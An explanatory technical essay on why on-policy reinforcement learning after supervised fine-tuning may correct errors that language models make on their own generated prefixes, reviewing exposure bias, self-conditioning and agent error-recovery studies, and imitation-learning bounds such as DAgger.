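# Supervised fine-tuning followed by on-policy reinforcement learning: why the second stage corrects errors the first cannot see

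## The two training stages and the argument for the second

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the network on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, which makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a pretrained model that continues the text "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. All later training is called post-training, and for most current models it has two main stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes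 the better-rated ones more likely.

The second stage is more expensive because every round needs new answers and new scores, and Lambert says it requires far more infrastructure than supervised training. A common explanation of why it is worth the expense is that imitation trains a model on other people's text, while a model in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Stating that explanation precisely requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

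### The model as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, depending on the situation. For a language model the action is the next token, and the situation, or state, is the prompt together with everything generated so far. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The state at step $t$ is $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the probability of a whole answer is a product over its steps:

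$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid s_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid s_2)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T \mid s_T),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Each token the model picks becomes part of the next state, so an answer is a path through states. One complete path sampled from the model is a rollout.

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, points out that the same token can be a different lesson in different states: learning to write a number after correct working is one change to the policy, and learning to write it after inconsistent working is another. Nie also defines how often a policy $\pi$ finds itself in a state $s$, averaged over prompts and over the positions in an answer:

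$$d^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts of } \pi}\left[\frac{\text{number of steps spent in } s}{\text{length of the answer}}\right].$$

This distribution moves whenever the policy moves. Training that changes one early token also changes which later states the model will ever see.

Some papers, including *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), treat the entire answer as a single action, after which the model receives a reward and the episode ends. That suits a reward given once per answer. The argument for the second stage, however, requires dividing the answer into smaller steps, because treating it as a single action leaves no way to represent an error partway through.

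### What supervised fine-tuning trains on

SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^\star)\sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples and $y^\star$ an example answer. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

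The important detail is the $\star$ to the right of the bar. For example, the prompt might be "What is 6 × 7 + 5?" and the example answer "6 × 7 = 42, and 42 + 5 = 47." If each number is one token, the model might assign probability 0.9 to 42 and 0.08 to 48 after "6 × 7 =".

| State in supervised training | Target token | State in use, if the model has written 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 = | 42 | 6 × 7 = |
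| 6 × 7 = 42, and | 42 | 6 × 7 = 48, and |
| 6 × 7 = 42, and 42 + 5 = | 47 | 6 × 7 = 48, and 48 + 5 = |

In training, the model receives a small penalty for its uncertainty at the first row, then continues to the second row from the correct 42, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues from its own output. About one time in twelve it writes 48 and has to continue from the right-hand column, where the examples supply no target. Even if it then adds correctly, it gets 48 + 5 = 53 instead of 47. It would need to go back and correct the 48, but clean example answers never show a correction.

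Each SFT pass over the example raises the 0.9 and makes 48 rarer, but SFT doesn't directly train the model on what to do after the slip has happened. *Controllable AI* (2026), which analyses generative models as dynamical systems, points out that the model's own output never enters the loss. Training therefore doesn't account for how an error at one step affects the next, and small early errors can compound. This mismatch between training on correct prefixes and generating from the model's own prefixes is called exposure bias.

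The worry is older than large language models. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed choosing at random, at each training step, whether to give the network the true previous token or one it had sampled itself, and using its own samples more often as it improved. Making this choice once per sequence worked much worse, probably because a barely trained network compounded its own errors. Later that year, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* combined ordinary supervised training with REINFORCE, an early RL algorithm. The network generated sequences under its own policy and received a reward at the end for how well they matched a reference. The paper argued that this avoids exposure bias and also trains the network directly on the measure people will use to judge its output. These benefits are separate, and much of the later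 confusion comes from attributing the effects of one to the other.

### What reinforcement learning trains on

The usual RL objective for a language model is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_x$ is a set of prompts without answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, which may come from checking the result, predicting what people prefer, or judging the answer against written principles. The model now generates the answer $y$ itself. In the arithmetic case, the reward could be 1 for an answer that ends in 47 and 0 for any other.

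The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when RL began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the model's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the log-ratio for that answer is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.07, against a possible reward of 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. Ouyang and colleagues used the supervised model as the reference and applied the penalty at each token to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in a learned reward.

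The two objectives are formally closer than they look. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the SFT update as an RL update with the reward $\mathbf{1}\{y = y^\star\}/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This reward is zero for any answer except an exact copy of the example, and the less likely the model was to produce the copy, the larger the reward. The identity is correct but does little to close the gap in states. A model that writes 48, corrects the mistake and ends at 47 gets zero under this reward, just like one that ends at 53, but it would get full marks under a check on the final number.

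Nie distinguishes such methods by where the states come from and what training signal the model receives there.

| Method | Source of the states | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | The example's next token |
| Distillation on a teacher's text | A teacher model's answers | The teacher's tokens or probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The student's own rollouts | The teacher's probabilities or continuations |
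| Reinforcement learning | The current model's rollouts | A reward |

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. On-policy distillation trains on the student's own states but uses no reward, which complicates the case for crediting RL in particular. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) classifies it as imitation, like SFT, and distinguishes the two by whether the training average is taken over the student's policy, as in on-policy distillation, or the expert's, as in SFT.

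### On-policy is not the same as online

On-policy training uses rollouts of the current model. Off-policy training uses text from any other source, including people, other models and earlier versions of the same model. A separate distinction is whether training is online, with new data arriving as it runs, or offline, with a dataset that was complete at the start. A developer who commissions new human-written answers every week and trains on them is training online but off-policy.

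In practice, the online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions tend to coincide, because the easiest way to stay on-policy is to keep generating new data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the difference as a matter of degree. Its experiments generate text with a separate copy of the model and refresh that copy after every $s$ training updates. With $s = 1$, the data is always current. With $s = 100$, it can come from a model almost 100 updates old. With $s = \infty$, the copy never changes, which is the offline case.

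### From human feedback to reasoning models

The two-stage recipe became standard with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues developed at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, then collected human rankings of model outputs for another 33,000. They trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then ran RL against it on 31,000 prompts. People preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to GPT-3's, and the RL model's answers to both. The researchers' stated aim was to make models follow users' intentions, and they did not add the second stage to address exposure bias.

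Training recipes have since grown. In late 2024, Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a small RL run on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, meaning scores from a program or a known answer. DeepSeek made this kind of RL the central stage in 2025. Its R1-Zero model went straight from pretraining to RL with no supervised stage. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the model checked and reconsidered its own working, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a supervised stage before RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the full sequence was SFT, RL, SFT and RL again, with the second supervised round built from the RL model's own best answers.

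By late 2026 the order had become routine. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls SFT followed by RL and on-policy distillation "the standard paradigm" and follows it unchanged. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short supervised phase that sets response formats and tool-call syntax, followed by large-scale RL. One exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models in which three models received SFT after RL and two others received no RL. The supervised data came mainly from other developers' models, so the three finished training mostly on text they had not generated. That is an odd choice if the last stage is meant to correct a model on its own states, but one team's recipe without a comparison run is weak evidence.

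Developers widely use the second stage, which shows that they find it valuable but doesn't explain why it helps. Lambert, who has trained many such models, writes that RL updates "generally help the model a lot" and adds that the literature does not really know the reason. Lambert also suggests parts of a different explanation. RL scores whole responses, whereas SFT works token by token, and RL trains a model on what to avoid as well as what to copy. Either difference could produce gains even if exposure bias were harmless.

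### The argument in six premises

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, commit themselves to one explanation. In their survey of the field, RL after SFT is not redundant because it addresses "failures that become visible only once the learner acts under its own policy". They have in mind errors that depend on a branch the model itself took, mistakes that accumulate, and poor recovery from partial answers that curated examples rarely contain. The claim organises existing work and does not rest on a new experiment, and the authors are careful to describe tendencies instead of laws. Call a state that the model reaches by continuing from its own output a learner state. The reasoning then comes to this:

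1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the states of the example answers.
2. In use, the model reaches other states, because it continues from its own output.
3. On some of those learner states it fails, in ways that supervised fine-tuning leaves uncorrected.
4. On-policy RL samples those states and changes the model's behaviour on them.
5. Good behaviour is already reachable from those states, so that sampling will sometimes find it.
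6. The reward tells good behaviour from bad there.

If all six premises hold, a round of RL after SFT will repair errors that SFT could not detect. Some premises are less certain than others. SFT uses the examples' states by the construction of its loss, and no one disputes that a model sampling its own tokens will sometimes leave those states. It is less clear how far the model strays and whether straying does any harm. A network trained only on clean working may still handle messy working well, since handling text outside the training set is what makes language models useful. The argument therefore depends most on the third premise.

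The fourth is ambiguous, as the arithmetic example shows. RL could teach the model to recover after writing 48, or to avoid writing 48 at all. Avoiding it requires a change at "6 × 7 =", a state that the examples contain and that SFT also trains on. Both changes raise the score, but only recovery corrects the model's behavior in a state that SFT never trained on, so a higher score after RL cannot by itself confirm the argument.

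The last two premises may not hold for a given model and reward. If the model never corrects a wrong product, no rollout will contain an example of the correction for it to learn from. Zhao and colleagues accordingly say that on-policy training does not reliably import behaviour outside a model's effective support, their term for what it already does often enough to matter. A reward that checks only the final number can also credit incorrect working. It gives full marks to "6 × 7 = 48, and 48 + 5 = 47" because the two errors cancel.

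The following sections test each premise against theory and experiment. They also test the claim that no method that uses less compute does as well, which people often attach to the argument although the six premises don't imply it. On-policy distillation also trains on states the learner itself reaches, but it gets a signal at every token, while RL often gets one score per answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers replaced an entire stage of mixed RL with on-policy distillation, but the specialist models they trained for this purpose had each gone through fine-tuning and then RL.

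## What a learner-state failure is and how to test for one

According to the third premise, a model makes errors in some of the states it reaches by continuing its own output, and supervised fine-tuning leaves those errors in place. Testing this requires a definition that excludes ordinary mistakes. A learner-state failure is an error that occurs on learner states and that a test on the states in the training examples does not reveal. In the arithmetic example, the model commits one when it has written 48 after "6 × 7 =" and goes on to 53 without correcting the mistake. A test that always supplies correct working never shows what the model does after 48. Writing 48 is itself an ordinary mistake, because the training examples contain the state just before it, and testing the model there will reveal the slip about one time in twelve.

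### The prefix-swap test

The definition suggests an experiment: hold the task fixed, change only who wrote the prefix (the part of the answer that already exists), and compare how well the model continues. Write $A_\pi(x, c)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ continues correctly on task $x$ from prefix $c$. The size of the failure at step $t$ is then

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}\big[A_\pi(x, c^\star_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[A_\pi(x, c^\pi_t)\big],$$

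where $c^\star_t$ is the first $t$ steps of a reference answer and $c^\pi_t$ is an equally long prefix from the model's own rollout.

Suppose the model finishes correctly 99% of the time after writing 42 and 3% of the time after writing 48, and it writes 48 one time in twelve. Across all its own prefixes, it finishes correctly about 91% of the time, which is 8 points below its rate after 42. If we count only the runs where it wrote 48, the gap is 96 points. Most published measurements are conditional in this way. They show how badly a model performs after an error, which is a poor guide to how much fixing those failures would raise its overall score.

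The result also depends on how the test defines a correct continuation. If it scores each step given what came before, 48 + 5 = 53 passes, and a gap means that old errors cause new ones. If it scores the final result, 53 fails, and the gap also includes old errors that the model never repaired.

Several other things make models answer wrongly, and the swap helps to tell them apart:

- A model that lacks the necessary knowledge fails from the reference prefix too.
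- Bad demonstrations teach errors that appear in the demonstrations' own states. A model that learned a wrong multiplication table gets 6 × 7 wrong however clean the working before it. (Demonstrations that are correct but never show a correction are a different matter, and they are what the argument for the second stage blames.)
- An unfamiliar prompt changes $x$, which the test holds fixed.
- Models tend to get worse as their context grows, whatever the context contains, which is why the two prefixes must have equal length.

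In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers often treat the number of steps in a task and the amount of text a model can attend to as the same property.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran something close to a clean prefix swap on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running sum and report the result. If "alone" is 46 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies to "alone" and then "doubt" are 46 and −18. In the basic version, the model must answer without writing out any working.

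The researchers tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Longer runs give a model more chances to make an error, so this result alone doesn't show that later turns are harder. A more informative measure is turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous sum at a given turn, whether or not that sum was right. It would stay flat if every turn were equally hard, but it fell as the runs went on.

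Accuracy could decline over many turns because the context grows or because it contains errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history has no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from length. They found that this decline was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and using a larger model did not help.

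Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation, since a transcript full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Better prediction doesn't fix this and may make it worse.

This is good evidence that errors in a prefix cause new errors, but weaker evidence of how much harm they do in practice, because the researchers invented the wrong answers and chose how many to insert. The difficulty of the step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which used the same Qwen3 family, reports that performance held steady on a counter that only goes up by one, whereas it had failed on the running sum. For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld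 resembled self-conditioning. They warn that whether a single step in such a run was correct is often a matter of opinion.

### Why thinking models do not settle the question

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out their working before each reply, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. RL trained Qwen3 to think this way, which suggests but does not prove that RL removed the effect.

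Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The first is that RL may have turned the model away from continuing the text and towards getting the task right. The second is that the software deletes the model's reasoning after each turn, so the model thinks about the next turn afresh. When the researchers read this reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers. Self-conditioning also eased, without any training, when they removed old turns from the context of non-thinking models. Written reasoning alone does not explain the result, because Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned. The thinking models differ from the others in their training, computation per turn and reliance on the history, and the experiment varies all three together.

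A different kind of swap casts more doubt on RL as the explanation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed an identical error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. If it corrects the user and not itself, it cannot be short of knowledge. Tsui defines the blind spot for an error $e$ as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid e \text{ in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid e \text{ in the user's message})},$$

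so that 0 means equal treatment and 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own reply. Across 14 models without a thinking mode, the average was 64.5%.

Qwen3 is again useful here because the same model can run with thinking on or off. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the planted errors with thinking off and 89.4% with thinking on. With thinking off and the single word "Wait" added after the error, it recovered from 79.3%. The model had been trained with RL in all three cases, so RL training is not sufficient to make a model reliably recover from errors.

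RL may not be necessary either. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, many of which contain corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. Ordinary supervised datasets contain almost no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that mark a change of mind, and this absence is a plausible cause of the blind spot. But such traces usually come from models trained with RL, so RL may still be indirectly responsible for the improvement.

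Another experiment suggests the opposite. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reports results by Kang and colleagues, who varied the share of their supervised data that showed a wrong answer being corrected. Raising that share from 0% to 100% changed Llama 3.1 8B's rate of correcting wrong answers from 5.0% to 5.3%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 4.1% to 3.6%.

The kind of error probably explains much of this disagreement. A planted error is often one that the model would never have made and can easily spot, whereas its own errors are ones it has already missed. When Tsui took errors that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, but nobody has shown that models could have recognized most of their real mistakes.

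### How often agents recover

An agent is a model that works on a task by taking actions, such as clicking, typing or calling a program, and reading the results. Its errors alter files and databases as well as text. In 2026, several groups measured how often agents correct such errors, and their figures range from almost never to more than half the time.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-RecoveryEval, a benchmark built from 184 desktop tasks that take more than 60 steps on average. The researchers ran six models, collected 619 failed runs and had annotators mark the root cause of each: the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have solved the task. The annotators repaired unrelated earlier mistakes so that the part of each run to be replayed contained a single fault. The researchers then replayed the run to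 a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause and let the same model continue with a budget of 100 steps.

GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks from a clean start but succeeded in 15 of 69 cases (21.7%) from its own failed prefixes. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate from failed prefixes, at 23.7%, and two of the open models stayed below 1%.

The two GPT 5.5 figures cover different sets of tasks, so the 63-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of a bad prefix. The 85.0% covers every task, while the 69 cases come from 27 runs that had already failed once, presumably on harder tasks than average. A fair comparison would give the model a correct prefix of equal length on those same tasks. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with EvoCUA-32B, one of the weaker of the six models. On tasks the model had failed, rewinding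 the computer to an intermediate point worked better than starting over, especially when the model had few attempts. So those tasks were not simply too hard for the model, although the experiment has no condition in which it continues from the unrepaired error.

The hints in OS-RecoveryEval give cleaner evidence because the task and the starting state stay the same. A hint that an earlier error existed raised GPT 5.5's recovery rate by 5.8 points. A hint giving the step, the application and the type of error raised it by 20.3 points, to 42.0%. In those extra cases, the model could apparently make the repair but had not detected the error or its location without the hint. More than half of the cases still failed with the detailed hint, so failure to detect the error is only part of the problem.

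Hu and colleagues also tested directly whether supervised training leaves these failures uncorrected. More training on clean, successful runs raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from a clean start from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%, or 2 cases in 571. Training on 8,577 examples of recovery raised the clean-start score to 24.5% and the recovery rate to 10.3%. Both were supervised fine-tuning, so the third premise holds for clean examples but not for supervised fine-tuning in general. However, the recovery examples started from errors that models made themselves, and the model being trained wrote 78.4% of the repairs, using hints that the researchers later deleted. Much of the data therefore came from the kind of states that RL would visit, even though the loss was supervised.

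Two other studies count errors differently. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had a judge model mark every explicit error in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tool-use benchmarks. About 84% of the runs contained at least one. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) combined model annotation with expert review to label 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks, including ones the agent fixed within a step or two.

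| Study | What counts as an error | What counts as recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The root cause of a failed run | The whole task succeeds | 0.4% to 23.7%, depending on the model |
| Li and Cai | Any explicit error the judge model finds | The agent later corrects that error | 18.7% of erroneous steps; every error fixed in 14.2% of runs that had any |
| Duan and colleagues | Any incorrect local state | The local problem disappears | 54.8% on desktop tasks, 32.8% on web tasks |

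Differences in definition explain much of the spread. OS-RecoveryEval excludes by design every error that an agent undid on its first attempt, so the errors it samples are harder to correct. Duan and colleagues include errors that the agent notices at once, such as a click in the wrong field, and unproductive loops that end without the agent ever recognising them. Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer. Recovery also depends on the kind of error. Of the 48 unaided recoveries in OS-RecoveryEval that began right after the error, 33 repaired execution errors such as misplaced clicks, which leave a visible trace on the screen, and none repaired a flawed plan. Even so, agents repaired only 33 of 118 execution errors.

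Fixing individual errors also doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete the task. In the runs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none. Success on the whole task is the better measure for the argument about the second stage, and the more favourable study offers only weak support by that measure.

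Some definitions are stricter still. In their main experiment, Bang and colleagues induce an error and count a recovery only if the agent restores the earlier state so exactly that replaying the original actions gives the original result. Agents rarely did this unprompted, but did it more than ten times as often when given an explicit instruction and a description of the target state. An agent that reached the goal by another route would fail this test, so it is a good measure of whether an agent can undo damage but a poor measure of usefulness. *SecondChance* (2026) separately scores whether the agent corrects the error, tells the user about it and completes the task. It also records whether anyone could have fixed the error. If an agent has emailed the wrong person, for example, the email cannot be unsent, so training can only help by preventing the error.

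The prefix swap is more complicated for agents, because editing the text of an agent's history doesn't change the files and records the agent has already altered. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and let another model take over. With a truthful note about the error, the new model got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the database. Comparing a clean transcript with a messy one therefore means little for an agent unless the researcher also makes the files and records match each transcript.

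### Hard cases

A wrong prefix can reduce a model's accuracy even if the model did not write it. In the plainest example, *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into the context, picking them at random instead of taking them from the model. One such answer cut accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five cut it by 24% to 62%. The name "self-conditioning" is therefore slightly misleading, because the harm depends on the error being present and, as Tsui's experiment indicates, on whether it appears in the model's own turn.

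By the definition, a planted error produces a learner state only if the model would sometimes write that error itself. A weakness that appears after random answers matters for the second stage in proportion to how often the model's own rollouts reach similar prefixes, because on-policy RL never practises on prefixes they don't reach. Tool errors are a separate case because the agent doesn't cause them, so it can learn to recover from them but not to avoid them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated a tool's failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported the failure, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

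An early error may also surface many steps later. In OS-RecoveryEval, perception, planning and termination errors stayed invisible for a median of 17 steps. The original error may well have happened in a clean state like those in supervised examples, which would make it an ordinary mistake. The learner-state failures are the later steps at which the agent could have checked its work and didn't. A test that scores steps one at a time misses these failures because each step may be reasonable given the one before, so the test has to let the run finish.

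Delaying the takeover makes the test harder to interpret. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so when they took control 25 steps after the error, the screenshot of the original mistake was no longer in context. None of the six models recovered in any of these cases. Hu and colleagues regard the lost evidence as a key reason for the collapse, so the failures shouldn't be attributed entirely to the policy. The proper control is a correct run of the same length with the same screenshots missing.

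The last case is a confident answer to a question the model cannot answer, such as a precise date for an obscure chemist's birthday. The error begins at the first word of the reply, when the state is just the prompt. Supervised examples can contain that state, so the opening mistake is not a learner-state failure. Swapping in a correct prefix doesn't help diagnose it, because a prefix such as "I don't know" is already a complete answer.

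The mismatch here is in the target, not the state. An example written by someone who knows the date trains the model to give a date, although this model has not learned it and should decline to answer. A reward for abstaining can influence that choice, but this corrects a different problem from exposure bias.

Errors that follow the first false detail can still be learner-state failures. Tsui cites earlier work in which a model's later text stayed consistent with its first false claim. If the model would reject that detail when a user proposed it, the model had enough knowledge to stop but continued. If it would also accept the detail from a user, it lacks the knowledge, and training on its own prefixes will not supply it.

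## Whether small errors compound over a long answer

The prefix-swap experiments measure how one bad prefix affects the text that follows it. People who argue for a second stage often make the stronger claim that errors lead to more errors, so a model with a tiny error rate per token will still fail on long answers. The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, such as a person steering a car. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy on recordings of the expert to predict the action the expert took in each situation. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions.

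### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of a cloned policy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. If $J$ is a policy's expected total cost, then

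$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\epsilon .$$

Until its first disagreement, the clone follows the expert's path and pays what the expert pays. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, the clone's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After that, the training data says nothing about what the clone will do, so the proof assumes the worst: a cost of 1 on each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain, including the current one. Adding up the possibilities gives

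$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon .$$

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100. That is the cost of failing at every step, so the bound is no help at this length. A simple model gives more useful numbers. Suppose the clone slips with probability 1% at each step while it is on course. If it never gets back, the expected number of steps it spends off course is

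$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big) \approx 37 .$$

If it is back on course at the very next step, the expected number is 1.

| Steps in the task | Never recovers | Recovers after ten steps | Recovers after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 91 | 10 |

The error rate is the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from recovery. Without recovery, doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the damage, but this quadratic growth lasts only while errors are still rare. In a very long task, the clone is off course almost all the time, so the damage grows only in proportion to length.

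The bound assumes the worst, but some tasks really do behave that badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ when it sees the correct previous output. Running on its own outputs for $T$ steps, it makes an expected

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12$$

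mistakes, which is about 29 in 100 steps at an error rate of 1%. The formula describes a process in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to cancel it.

### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy to copy those actions.
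2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches through its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep whichever policy does best on held-out tests.

In the arithmetic example, the first policy sometimes writes "6 × 7 = 48". A person who saw this would go back and write 42, and DAgger adds that correction to the training data for the next policy. The expert can also take some of the actions while DAgger collects new states, which keeps an early, weak policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

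DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a single mistake costs if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let $Q^{\pi^\star}(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert finish. The recoverability parameter $u$ is a number such that, for every action and every state the learner reaches,

$$Q^{\pi^\star}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^\star}(s,\pi^\star) \le u .$$

If the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ of the states that the learner itself visits, then

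$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + u\,T\,\epsilon_{\text{own}} .$$

The proof compares a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes, with $t$ increasing by one each time. Neighbouring runs differ by a single decision, which worsens the result by at most $u$ if the learner and expert disagree and has no effect if they agree. Adding up the $T$ differences gives the bound.

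With $u = 1$, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps gives a cost of at most 1, as in the last column of the table. But if a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the cost can again grow quadratically with $T$. Ross and colleagues note that in this worst case, training on the learner's states is not guaranteed to improve on cloning. The task and the expert determine $u$, so training cannot reduce it.

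The two bounds also use error rates measured on different states, the expert's for cloning and the learner's for DAgger. The learner's states may be harder. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies has an error on its own states close to $\epsilon_N$, the average error of the best single policy across all the states collected. If no policy available to the learner can handle both clean and messy states, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

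DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game, where a person served as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planner did. Supervised fine-tuning has no expert to respond to the model's mistakes. Its examples were complete before the model made any, and paying people to continue millions of faulty answers would be expensive. On-policy distillation instead uses a teacher model as the expert.

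### Why scheduled sampling was not enough

Scheduled sampling, the 2015 method that sometimes feeds a network its own previous token during training, resembles DAgger in that it collects the learner's states, but it skips the step in which an expert supplies a new target. If the reference caption for a picture is "a cat sleeping on a sofa" and the network samples "sleeping" as its second word, the target for the third word is still "sleeping", so the network learns to write "a sleeping sleeping".

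Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the scheduled sampling objective is improper, meaning that the true data distribution does not get the best score. A network trained this way can therefore settle on the wrong distribution even with unlimited data.

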